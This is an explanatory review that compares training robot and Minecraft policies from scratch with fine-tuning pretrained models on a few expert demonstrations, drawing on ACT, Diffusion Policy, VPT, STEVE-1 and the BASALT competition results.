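# Behavioural Cloning from Scratch versus Fine-Tuning a Pretrained Model on Few Expert Demonstrations

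## Three ways to use a small set of demonstrations

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest way to teach a machine by example. A computer records what an expert sees and does at every moment of a task. A program is then trained by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the observation. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the program is called a policy. Policies are now almost always neural networks. Engineers have applied the method to self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and most current work on teaching robot arms to handle objects relies on it.

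For most of that time, researchers trained a new policy for each new task, using only that task's recordings. In the 2020s they began to train large policies on many tasks or games at once (some call them foundation models for control) and to release them for others to adapt. A person with a handful of demonstrations can now train a small policy from random weights, continue training a large pretrained one, or skip training and keep the recordings as a library for the machine to search and copy from. Researchers have compared these options in video games and on real robots, and the ranking varies from case to case.

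### Twenty recordings of a ball and a cup

Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control and puts a ball in a cup 20 times, with the ball starting in a new spot each time. Each attempt takes ten seconds, and a computer records the camera images and the arm's commands 50 times a second, the rate used in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao et al., 2023). The 20 recordings then contain 10,000 pairs of observation and action.

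Twenty demonstrations of 500 pairs each give 10,000 pairs, but they are closer to 20 examples than to 10,000. The pairs in one demonstration show one ball position and one path towards it, in nearly identical pictures. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make this point formally. The standard guarantee on a cloned policy's prediction error tightens with the number of demonstrations but not with their length, because the steps within a demonstration depend on each other.

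Training from scratch means behavioural cloning on these pairs alone. The network starts with random weights, trains on the 10,000 pairs many times over, and must learn from them what a ball looks like, which parts of the picture don't matter, and how the arm moves. Fine-tuning uses the same pairs and the same kind of weight updates, but the network has already trained on perhaps hundreds of thousands of recordings of other tasks. Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps or freezes most of the weights.

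Retrieval leaves the policy's weights alone. The computer stores the 10,000 moments, each with a compact numerical description of its image. During use it describes the current camera image in the same way, finds the stored moments that match best, and copies what the expert did next. VINN, a retrieval method that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline, takes a weighted average of the actions from the closest matches. The descriptions have to come from somewhere, and VINN gets them from a pretrained image network that it tunes further on the demonstrations, so retrieval tends to lean on pretraining too. Its typical failure is easy to imagine: the ball lies three centimetres from any recorded position, and the arm faithfully closes its gripper on the recorded one. (Retrieval can also feed training, by searching a large archive for recordings that resemble the 20 and training on both.)

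### One objective, two starting points

Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. Behavioural cloning looks for the weights that minimise the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, summed over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

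A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, so the sum penalises a policy most for giving the expert's actions very low probabilities. Robot commands are usually continuous numbers such as joint angles. If the policy's distribution over them is a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the sum amounts to minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded commands.

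Fine-tuning usually minimises the same sum over the same pairs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works on robot policies and related systems, describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default way to adapt a pretrained model. (Some teams then use reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves by trial and error, but that method has different data needs.) The name "behavioural cloning versus fine-tuning" is therefore slightly misleading, because both are behavioural cloning and the difference is the value of $\theta$ before the first update.

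With 20 demonstrations, that difference can matter a great deal. A large network can fit all 10,000 pairs almost perfectly with many different sets of weights, which behave quite differently when the ball lands somewhere new. The recordings don't determine which set training reaches, so that depends largely on the starting weights.

### Why small errors grow

A policy can predict the expert's actions very well on recorded data and still fail at the task, because its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose a robot arm drifts a centimetre to the left of every recorded path. The camera image no longer quite resembles anything in the training data, so the next prediction is a little worse and the arm drifts further. The mismatch between training situations and those met in use is called distribution shift, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called compounding error. Dean Pomerleau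 ran into this problem in 1988 with a neural network that steered a van. Human drivers stay on the road, so their recordings contained no examples of getting back onto it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the policy $\pi$ disagree with the expert $\pi^*$ with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. Then the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

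$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Doubling the task's length can quadruple the extra cost. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the length.

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Assume that any mistake is fatal, so that after one wrong action the policy never gets back on track. With an error rate of 2% per decision, the ball ends up in the cup only if every decision is right:

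- over 100 decisions, $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, or 13% success;
- over 10 decisions, $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, or 82% success.

The expected number of wasted steps grows faster than the length of the task. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and every step from there on is wasted. Summing over $t$ gives about 57 wasted steps out of 100 for the long task and about one out of 10 for the short one, so a task ten times as long wastes about 55 times as many steps. At 50 decisions a second, the ball task has 500 decisions, and under the same assumption a 90% success rate would allow about one mistake in 4,700 decisions.

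Real tasks are more forgiving than this, because an arm that nudges the ball can often try again. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only linearly, as $uT\epsilon$, if the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an added cost of at most $u$ and if $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Their DAgger algorithm aims to lower that error rate by letting the policy act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation, and retraining on the enlarged dataset. This requires an available expert, so it isn't an option for someone who has only 20 finished recordings.

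Two later results seem to conflict on whether the quadratic penalty is unavoidable with fixed recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can escape it without further assumptions, even one that may query the expert. Foster and colleagues prove that behavioural cloning with the log-probability objective above can achieve linear growth. The results differ because the quadratic growth remains when the policy must learn a separate rule for each time step, but can be avoided when it uses the same weights at every step. Robot policies do share their weights, which favours the linear result. But the linear guarantee also assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and people steering robots don't. For inconsistent experts, Foster and colleagues find that the quadratic growth returns unless further conditions hold.

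### Action chunks

One way is to have the policy make fewer decisions. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts from a single observation, so the network models $\pi_\theta(a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before switching to the next one. Zhao and colleagues introduced the technique to robot learning in its current form, at about the same time as the Diffusion Policy work described below. In the worked example, chunks of ten actions reduce the number of decisions from 100 to 10 and raise the success rate from 13% to 82%.

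That arithmetic holds only if a chunk goes wrong as rarely as a single action does, which is not guaranteed. If each of the ten actions in a chunk had an independent 2% risk of error, the chunk would fail 18% of the time and ten chunks in a row would succeed 13% of the time, so chunking would gain nothing. Chunking helps only if the error rate per chunk stays below that 18%.

Predicting actions in chunks seems to help considerably in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained separate policies for a range of chunk lengths on two simulated two-armed tasks, with scripted and with human demonstrations. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400, where the policy acts with almost no new observations. They attributed much of the gain to the shorter sequence of decisions.

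The explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions has not held up well. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunked policies with "delayed" ones, which choose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as a single-step one, so if that explanation were right, it should do no better. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89%, and delayed policies 94%.

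Lazzati and colleagues offer other reasons for the gain. An older observation was made when the robot had drifted less. People also pause, for instance after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the present image can't tell the start of a pause from its end. Finally, a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different moments in the past, which works somewhat like averaging several policies. This last effect seems to matter on harder tasks. In a simulated tool-hanging task, single-step policies reached 28%, delayed ones 52% and chunked ones 75%. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also argues from control theory that chunking keeps small errors from feeding back on themselves and growing exponentially. So the fatal-mistake calculation only roughly explains why chunks help, though it is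 a good guide to why long tasks are hard.

### ACT, Diffusion Policy and vision-language-action models

Zhao and colleagues built the policy ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) to test chunking. It has about 80 million weights, takes in camera images and joint positions, and outputs the next $k$ target joint positions. Zhao and colleagues train a new policy for each task, typically on 50 demonstrations.

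*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the technique behind image generators to actions. The policy starts from a random sequence of actions and removes the noise in repeated passes, guided by the camera image, until a usable motion remains. Because the starting noise varies, it can produce one of several valid motions, such as going round an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a policy that averages them would drive straight into the obstacle.

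A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text from the web, and learns to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. The term dates from *RT-2* (2023), whose models write each action as text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Many later VLAs generate chunks of continuous commands instead, and most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion weights.

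### What pretrained weights can add, and why they may not

A policy whose pretrained vision network already separates objects from backgrounds can use its 20 demonstrations to learn the motion. Chi and colleagues tested this on a simulated assembly task with 200 demonstrations, changing only the image encoder, the part of the policy that turns pictures into features. A large encoder reached 22% success when trained from scratch and 98% when pretrained on captioned images and then fine-tuned. A small one reached 94% from scratch and 92% with pretraining, so pretraining helped only the encoder that was too large for the data. Freezing the pretrained encoder instead of fine-tuning it lowered success to 70% for the large one and 58% for the small one.

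A policy pretrained on robot recordings should also bring a plausible default behaviour, such as reaching towards the object, closing the gripper around it, and lifting before moving sideways. Fine-tuning on the 20 demonstrations then only has to adjust a motion that is roughly right. It is an open question how much of this comes from robot data and how much from web data. Kadam and Parsa report that for one VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, data from other robots and places mattered for performance in unfamiliar homes, while web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

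The defaults can also be wrong for the robot being trained. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work still needed to adapt a shared model to a particular robot. The pretrained policy may have learned from an overhead camera, while this robot's camera is at the side. It may output hand movements, while this arm expects joint angles. Even when the formats match, an instruction to move slightly forward can produce a different speed or pressure on another machine, which matters little for reaching but a lot for gripping a ball. The 20 recordings must correct each mismatch before they can teach the task.

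Larger policies also take longer to run. The table gives the time several policies need for one prediction. These times can't be used to rank the designs, because the hardware differs and a prediction yields a whole chunk of actions in some rows and a single action in others.

| Policy | Weights | Time per prediction | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 80 million | 10 ms, for a chunk | one RTX 2080 Ti | Zhao and colleagues |
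| Diffusion Policy | – | 100 ms, for a chunk | one RTX 3080 | Chi and colleagues |
| $\pi_0$ (VLA) | 3.3 billion | 73 ms, for a chunk | one RTX 4090 | Kadam and Parsa |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | about 170 ms, for one action | one RTX 4090 | Kadam and Parsa |
| RT-2 (VLA) | 55 billion | 330–1,000 ms, for one action | cloud service | Kadam and Parsa |

The original OpenVLA produces about six actions a second, while the ball recordings have 50. Predicting actions in chunks hides much of the delay and lets $\pi_0$ control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. But a robot that waits for each new chunk still pauses between chunks, and one that doesn't wait acts on an older camera image.

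### Counting the cost

A success rate means little without the price of getting it. The cost of one task has four parts:

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{P}{N} + R + C + m\,c$$

Here $P$ measures the resources used for pretraining, $N$ is the number of tasks that share that pretraining, $R$ is the time people spend recording demonstrations, $C$ is the computing for training on the task, $c$ is the computing per decision, and $m$ is the number of decisions the policy makes over its working life. The terms have different units, hours of human work or hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and keeping them separate is usually more informative than converting everything into money.

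For training from scratch, $P$ is zero unless the image encoder is pretrained. Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations in 30 to 60 minutes, including resets and failed attempts, so 20 recordings of the ball should take 12 to 24 minutes. Training ACT took them about five hours on a single consumer GPU. Retrieval cuts $C$ to little more than one pass over the images but raises $c$, because each decision requires searching the library.

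Fine-tuning has the same $R$ and often a moderate $C$, but the first term can be very large. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining OpenVLA took 21,500 GPU-hours on data-centre processors and that $\pi_0$ used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Spread over 1,000 tasks, the OpenVLA figure comes to 21.5 GPU-hours each, over four times ACT's entire training run and on faster hardware. Suppose pretraining halved the demonstrations a task needs, from 50 to 25, saving 15 to 30 minutes of recording. It would take 20,000 to 40,000 tasks for the saved recording time to match 10,000 hours of robot data.

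This calculation doesn't credit pretraining for situations that a pretrained policy may handle but that no amount of recording on one table would cover. Someone who downloads free weights can also leave out $P$, so a lab with one robot and a company deciding whether to build such a model can sensibly make different choices from the same success rates.

The four terms omit some human work. Domae and colleagues point out that published results seldom include how often someone readjusted a camera, stopped the arm before it hit something, or reset the scene by hand after a failure. Two policies with equal success rates may have needed very different amounts of that work.

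## Minecraft: fine-tuning a model trained on 70,000 hours of video

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials from a randomly generated world and turn them into tools and buildings. Each pickaxe lets the player mine the material for a better one. A player punches a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, and uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe. With that, the player mines cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe, then moves on to iron and diamond. A practised player needs about 50 seconds, or 970 actions, to make a crafting table, and often more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. Researchers can measure how far a policy gets by counting items.

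The web has an enormous amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't include the players' key presses and mouse movements, which behavioural cloning needs. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained one network to infer the missing actions and a second to imitate the players using those inferred actions. Many later Minecraft agents start from the second network, also called VPT.

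### Filling in the missing actions

OpenAI first paid freelance players $20 an hour and recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action behind each frame of a video clip.

The inverse dynamics model has a much easier job than a policy, which has to predict the player's next action from past frames alone. The model also sees the frames that follow, so if the view swings to the left, it can infer that the player has just moved the mouse to the left. On recordings held back from training, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found it about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. When they trained it on smaller amounts of play, the policies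 cloned from its labels stopped improving once it had about 100 hours, which costs about $2,000.

The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Many had a webcam picture or a channel logo over the game, or showed a different version of it. The team used a simple image classifier, trained on 8,800 frames that paid workers had sorted by hand, to select about 70,000 hours, and labelled all of them with the inverse dynamics model. Paying people to play for 70,000 hours at the same rate would have cost $1.4 million.

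Finally, the team cloned a policy with half a billion weights from the labelled videos. The objective is the one from the previous section, except that the actions are inferred:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ conditions on the frames up to the present, $o_1$ to $o_t$, while the inverse dynamics model $p_{\text{IDM}}$ conditions on the whole clip, up to $o_T$. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in 95%, so the team deleted idle frames from the training data. Pauses cause similar problems for robots.

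Baker and colleagues had the finished policy play for an hour at a time without further training (zero-shot). It chopped down trees, made planks, swam and hunted animals. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the paid players, and never made any tools.

### Two fine-tuning datasets

The team then fine-tuned the policy on two narrower datasets to improve its play in the first few minutes of a game. For the first, paid players had ten minutes to build a basic house in a new world from wood, sand and dirt. Many began by making a wooden pickaxe and then a set of stone tools. For the second, the team searched the 70,000 hours for videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1" and kept the first five minutes of each.

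| | Keyword-filtered videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of play | about 3,000 | about 420 |
| Actions | inferred | recorded |
| Fine-tuning | 16 A100 processors, 2 days | 16 A100 processors, 6 hours |
| Logs, relative to zero-shot | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| New skills | none | wooden and stone tools |

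The house-building recordings helped far more than the keyword-filtered videos, despite having a seventh of the hours. One likely reason is that the policy had already trained on the keyword-filtered videos, with the same inferred actions, as part of the 70,000 hours. The house-building recordings were new to it, had true action labels, and came from the same game software that the team used for testing. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences mattered.

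The multiples are also hard to interpret, because they count items and start from a tiny base. A 213-fold gain on 0.19 crafting tables an hour would be about 40 an hour, over seven times what the paid players made and more than any player needs. The multiples show that the policy now does certain things very often, which is weaker evidence that it plays well. They also don't cover houses, though according to OpenAI's summary the policy sometimes built a rudimentary shelter. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each item along the way, the keyword-tuned policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

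### Starting from random weights, or from less video

Baker and colleagues measured what the pretrained weights contribute by saving copies of the policy throughout pretraining, starting with the untrained network, and fine-tuning each copy on the house-building data. Fine-tuning the untrained copy means training from scratch on 420 hours of demonstrations. They describe the gap between this copy and the fully pretrained policy as stark, and show it in a graph without giving numbers.

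The baseline trained from scratch may be weaker than it had to be. Fine-tuning makes two passes over the data with a learning rate about a twelfth of the one used in pretraining, which suits a network that can already play. The design of the experiment suggests that the untrained copy was trained the same way. If so, it had little chance to learn much, and a longer run or a smaller network might have narrowed the gap.

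In a second experiment, policies were pretrained on different amounts of video, from 1 hour to 70,000, and then fine-tuned on the same house-building recordings. Before fine-tuning, only policies pretrained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After fine-tuning, the rates for crafting tables and wooden tools were orders of magnitude higher with 70,000 hours of pretraining than with small amounts, and stone tools appeared only at 70,000 hours.

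The data source and the network size also change along that scale. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours used the paid players' recordings, with true actions, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more used web videos with inferred actions. To save computing, the team used a network of 71 million weights at every point except the last, which is the half-billion-weight policy. The larger network also did better after fine-tuning when the team compared sizes separately, so some of the final jump, perhaps including the stone tools, may come from the network's size. The broader result looks more reliable. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of labelled play, training a labelling model and using it to label web video for pretraining seems to work much better than pretraining a policy on those hours directly.

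### Why fine-tuning kept improving after zero-shot play had levelled off

The policy's zero-shot play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but its play after fine-tuning kept improving until pretraining ended. Zero-shot play was therefore a poor guide to what the policy learned in the last two thirds of pretraining, which took about 100,000 processor-hours.

Baker and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. Without fine-tuning, the smallest network, with 71 million weights, played best and the largest played worst. After fine-tuning on the house-building data, the order reversed. Before fine-tuning, the larger networks had been better at predicting actions in web videos but worse at predicting them in the paid players' recordings. The team suspects that the larger networks had adapted too closely to how web videos look. Those videos vary in graphics settings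 and compression, and most of them look different from the test version of the game.

If that is right, pretraining teaches the policy how people play but also makes it depend on the look of web video. This dependence keeps the policy from showing what it has learned in zero-shot tests, and fine-tuning quickly removes the dependence. The supporting evidence is that after a few steps of fine-tuning on house-building, all the networks became much better at predicting actions in a separate set of paid recordings, and the largest network was now the best. Baker and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive.

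A simpler effect probably contributes too. The pretrained policy imitates whatever players in its training videos happen to be doing, and they are usually not making tools. It may be able to do much that it rarely attempts, and fine-tuning on house-building recordings makes such attempts more common. Either effect makes zero-shot success a poor way to choose which pretrained policy to fine-tune.

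### What the pretraining cost

Pretraining took about nine days on 720 V100 graphics processors:

$$720 \times 9 \times 24 = 155{,}520 \text{ processor-hours}$$

This is the $P$ in the previous section's cost formula, so the share per task, $P/N$, works out as follows:

| Tasks sharing the model | Pretraining per task (V100-hours) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 155,520 |
| 10 | 15,552 |
| 100 | 1,555 |
| 1,000 | 156 |
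| 10,000 | 16 |

Fine-tuning on the house-building data took 16 processors for six hours, or 96 processor-hours. Pretraining would have to be spread over 1,620 tasks to use that little compute per task. The true number is lower because fine-tuning used the newer and faster A100. Few groups have that many Minecraft tasks, so pretraining makes sense mainly for a model that many people share. OpenAI released the weights for others to reuse.

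The human costs were smaller. The labelled play for the inverse dynamics model cost around $40,000 and the house-building recordings about $8,000.

### How small the small dataset was

The 420 hours of house-building recordings are a small amount next to 70,000 hours of video, but far more than most people mean by a few demonstrations. At 10 to 20 minutes each, they amount to about 1,300 to 2,500 recordings of one task, or 30 million pairs of observation and action. The set is about 7,500 times as long as the 20 recordings of a ball and a cup in the previous section, which total 200 seconds.

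Baker and colleagues varied the pretraining data from 1 hour to 70,000 but never varied the 420 hours of demonstrations. So VPT is good evidence that the starting weights matter even with over a thousand demonstrations of a task. It has no results for 20 demonstrations, and it doesn't show how many a policy trained from scratch would need to catch up. The pretraining videos also show the same game the fine-tuned policy played, with the same controls. That is about as close a match as pretraining can have, and it makes transfer easier than it is for a robot policy pretrained on other robots.

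### STEVE-1: new behaviour for 60 dollars

VPT plays the way people in videos play and can't take instructions such as "dig a hole". *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) added this ability by fine-tuning a version of VPT with 248 million weights. The fine-tuning took 12 hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors and cost about $60.

Hindsight relabelling avoided most of the labelling by taking goals from the gameplay recordings themselves. For any point in a recording, whatever the player had reached at a chosen moment up to ten seconds later becomes the goal. The policy then learns by behavioural cloning to predict the player's actions given that goal. MineCLIP, a separate pretrained model that matches Minecraft video with text, turns each goal into a list of numbers that the policy takes as an extra input.

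Only the step that turns a written instruction into such a goal needs human labelling. To train a small network for this step, Lifshitz and colleagues wrote instructions for about 2,000 video segments of 16 frames each, 27 minutes of play in all. They added 8,000 instructions written by a language model and automatically matched them to similar clips.

The fine-tuned policy at first tended to ignore its instructions and carry on as VPT would. To counter this, the team computed each action's score twice, once with the goal and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

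$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, \text{goal}) - \lambda\, f(o)$$

With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the policy collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as with $\lambda = 0$. Habits inherited from pretraining can hurt as well as help, and here correcting for them required no extra data.

In games of two and a half minutes, the finished agent collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without instructions. It almost never succeeded at longer jobs when simply told to make planks or build a tower, but when told to gather the materials first and then to build, it made planks 70% of the time and a tower 50% of the time.

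Lifshitz and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights on the same data. That policy learned to dig up dirt fairly well but never learned to find and chop down trees, which every pretrained version could do. Digging requires holding a button for a few seconds with the ground in view. Chopping requires the player to find a tree, walk to it and keep hitting one spot, and a policy trained from scratch seems to need much more data to learn this.

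Most of STEVE-1's training data is not counted in the $60 or the 2,000 segments. The policy trained on 54 million frames, or 750 hours, of play with recorded actions. About 540 of those hours came from OpenAI's paid players and the rest from VPT. At $20 an hour, collecting the human part again would cost nearly $11,000. STEVE-1 was cheap because OpenAI had released both the weights and the recordings. Other researchers have reused the weights without any training, as an encoder for finding similar moments in stored demonstrations.

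### A stronger baseline from scratch

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) qualifies the finding that pretraining beats training from scratch in Minecraft. It compares several ways of learning from the 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had released. Each agent played 1,000 one-hour games, starting each with no items. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item.

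| Item | VPT, fine-tuned on keyword-filtered videos | From scratch | From scratch, told the current subtask | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | World model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 |

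The second column is the fairest comparison with VPT, since neither policy receives instructions. A policy trained from scratch on the paid players' recordings made a crafting table in 64% of games, against 5% for VPT, so the ranking reverses in this case.

But the comparison favours the newer policy in several ways. Hafner and colleagues used the VPT version tuned on keyword-filtered videos, not the house-building version, which had learned to make tools. Their own policies take images of 640 by 360 pixels, while VPT takes 128 by 128, which makes the small crafting menus hard to read. The paid players' recordings have true action labels and, according to Lifshitz and colleagues, include sessions of players trying to make a diamond pickaxe. So the policy trained from scratch had demonstrations of almost exactly the test task, while VPT had beginners' web videos. Hafner and colleagues also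 state that their dataset is 100 times smaller than VPT's, but they use the 270,000 hours of video VPT had before filtering. Their dataset is about 28 times smaller than the 70,000 hours VPT was trained on.

The last three columns allow a cleaner comparison because all three policies learn from the same recordings and receive the current subtask. Gemma 3 is a general model for images and text that had never been trained as a Minecraft policy. Fine-tuning it instead of starting from random weights barely changes the success rate for logs, but raises it from 54% to 77% for the stone pickaxe and from 0.6% to 11% for the iron pickaxe. The advantage grows with the length of the task, as we would expect if errors compound.

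The last policy started from a world model, a network that learns to predict the next frames of a video from the frames and actions before them. Hafner and colleagues pretrained the world model on the 2,541 hours alone, and the policy still beat Gemma 3 on every item in the table. The policy then practised inside the world model's predictions, which raised its success rate for the iron pickaxe to 29% and produced a diamond in 0.7% of games. The world model also needed few labelled actions. By one measure of image accuracy, having actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours closed 85% of the gap between having no actions and having all of them.

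### Minecraft agents in 2026

Recent agents mostly start from a general vision-language model, as the Gemma 3 policy does, and OpenAI's recordings are still used as demonstrations. The policy in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) learns from VPT's gameplay data, a later agent's recordings and play generated by scripts. The team added ten scripted demonstrations for each recipe missing from the collected recordings. Ten is the sort of number most people mean by "few demonstrations", but here they fill gaps in a much larger dataset.

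Scripts can also supply nearly all the training data. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a policy fine-tuned from a general model with 4 billion weights on 150 hours of scripted play, 27 of them from Minecraft. Those 27 hours contain 31,494 short episodes of mining, crafting and fighting. The house-building set was over 15 times as long but had perhaps a tenth as many recordings. For a policy that has to learn many short skills, the number of recordings is probably a better measure of dataset size than the number of hours.

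Demonstrations also help agents that later learn by trial and error. In *Player-1* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at 100 Minecraft tasks after supervised training on demonstrations alone. The success rate was 16.7% with reinforcement learning without the demonstrations, and 51.7% with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

Pretraining on even more video hasn't removed the need for labelled play. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), the agent Pan-4B learned from 500,000 hours of internet video, seven times VPT's amount, and was still trained afterwards on 2,000 hours of expert play with recorded actions. VPT's method of labelling video with actions and then cloning the behaviour has spread beyond games. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) lists successful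 uses in self-driving, computer-use agents, and robotics, where a generative model produced the videos.

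## Minecraft: retrieving demonstrations versus fine-tuning in the BASALT competition

One way to use Minecraft demonstrations with VPT is to fine-tune its released weights on them. Another is to keep the weights fixed, use VPT only to recognise situations, and copy what an expert did in a similar one. The 2022 BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks) competition included both approaches, and the retrieval agent scored well above the fine-tuned baseline. The retrieval agent's developers then compared the two approaches more closely on one of the competition's four tasks.

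### Four tasks without a reward function

The contest ran for four months and received 504 submissions from 63 teams. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe the tasks:

- find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface;
- use a bucket of water to make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then walk to a spot with a good view and end the game, which counts as taking a photograph;
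- fence in at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house, without harming the village;
- build a new house in the village's own style and give a short tour of it.

The organisers supplied no reward function for any of the tasks. A program can easily check whether a player holds a diamond, but nobody has a formula for judging whether a waterfall is beautiful. Substitute measures are easy to write, but an agent can score well on them without doing the task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a later paper describing the contest's data, uses the number of right-clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed, but warns against training an agent to maximise measures like this. Such an agent could score well by placing blocks all over the village. An expert can show what a suitable house is by building one, without having to define "suitable", and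 both behavioural cloning and retrieval can use a recording of the expert as it is.

The organisers reported supplying over 600 hours of demonstrations, but *BEDD* reports 361 hours in 13,928 videos, or 26 million observation-action pairs. The cave task has 5,466 videos of about a minute each, and the house task has 1,399 videos, with an average of six and a half minutes per house. Teams also received the VPT weights and a baseline agent, which the organisers made by fine-tuning VPT on the demonstrations with behavioural cloning.

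Paid judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better, or called a draw. The organisers kept 3,049 answers from 65 judges. Between 28% of answers (caves) and 44% (animal pens) were draws. TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming, turned the answers into a rating $x$ for each agent on each task, which the organisers rescaled:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

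Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. A score of 0 is therefore the average for the field, which included two human players and an agent that acted at random. The score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeded.

The rules also limited computing. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents from the teams' own code, allowing four days for all four tasks on one Tesla K80, an old and slow graphics processor. That is little compute for fine-tuning the larger versions of VPT, so the limit probably favoured methods that needed less.

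### What the top entries did

| Task | GoUp | UniTeam (retrieval) | voggite | Fine-tuned VPT baseline | Random actions | Human 1 | Human 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| Animal pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
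| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 | 2.17 | 2.43 |

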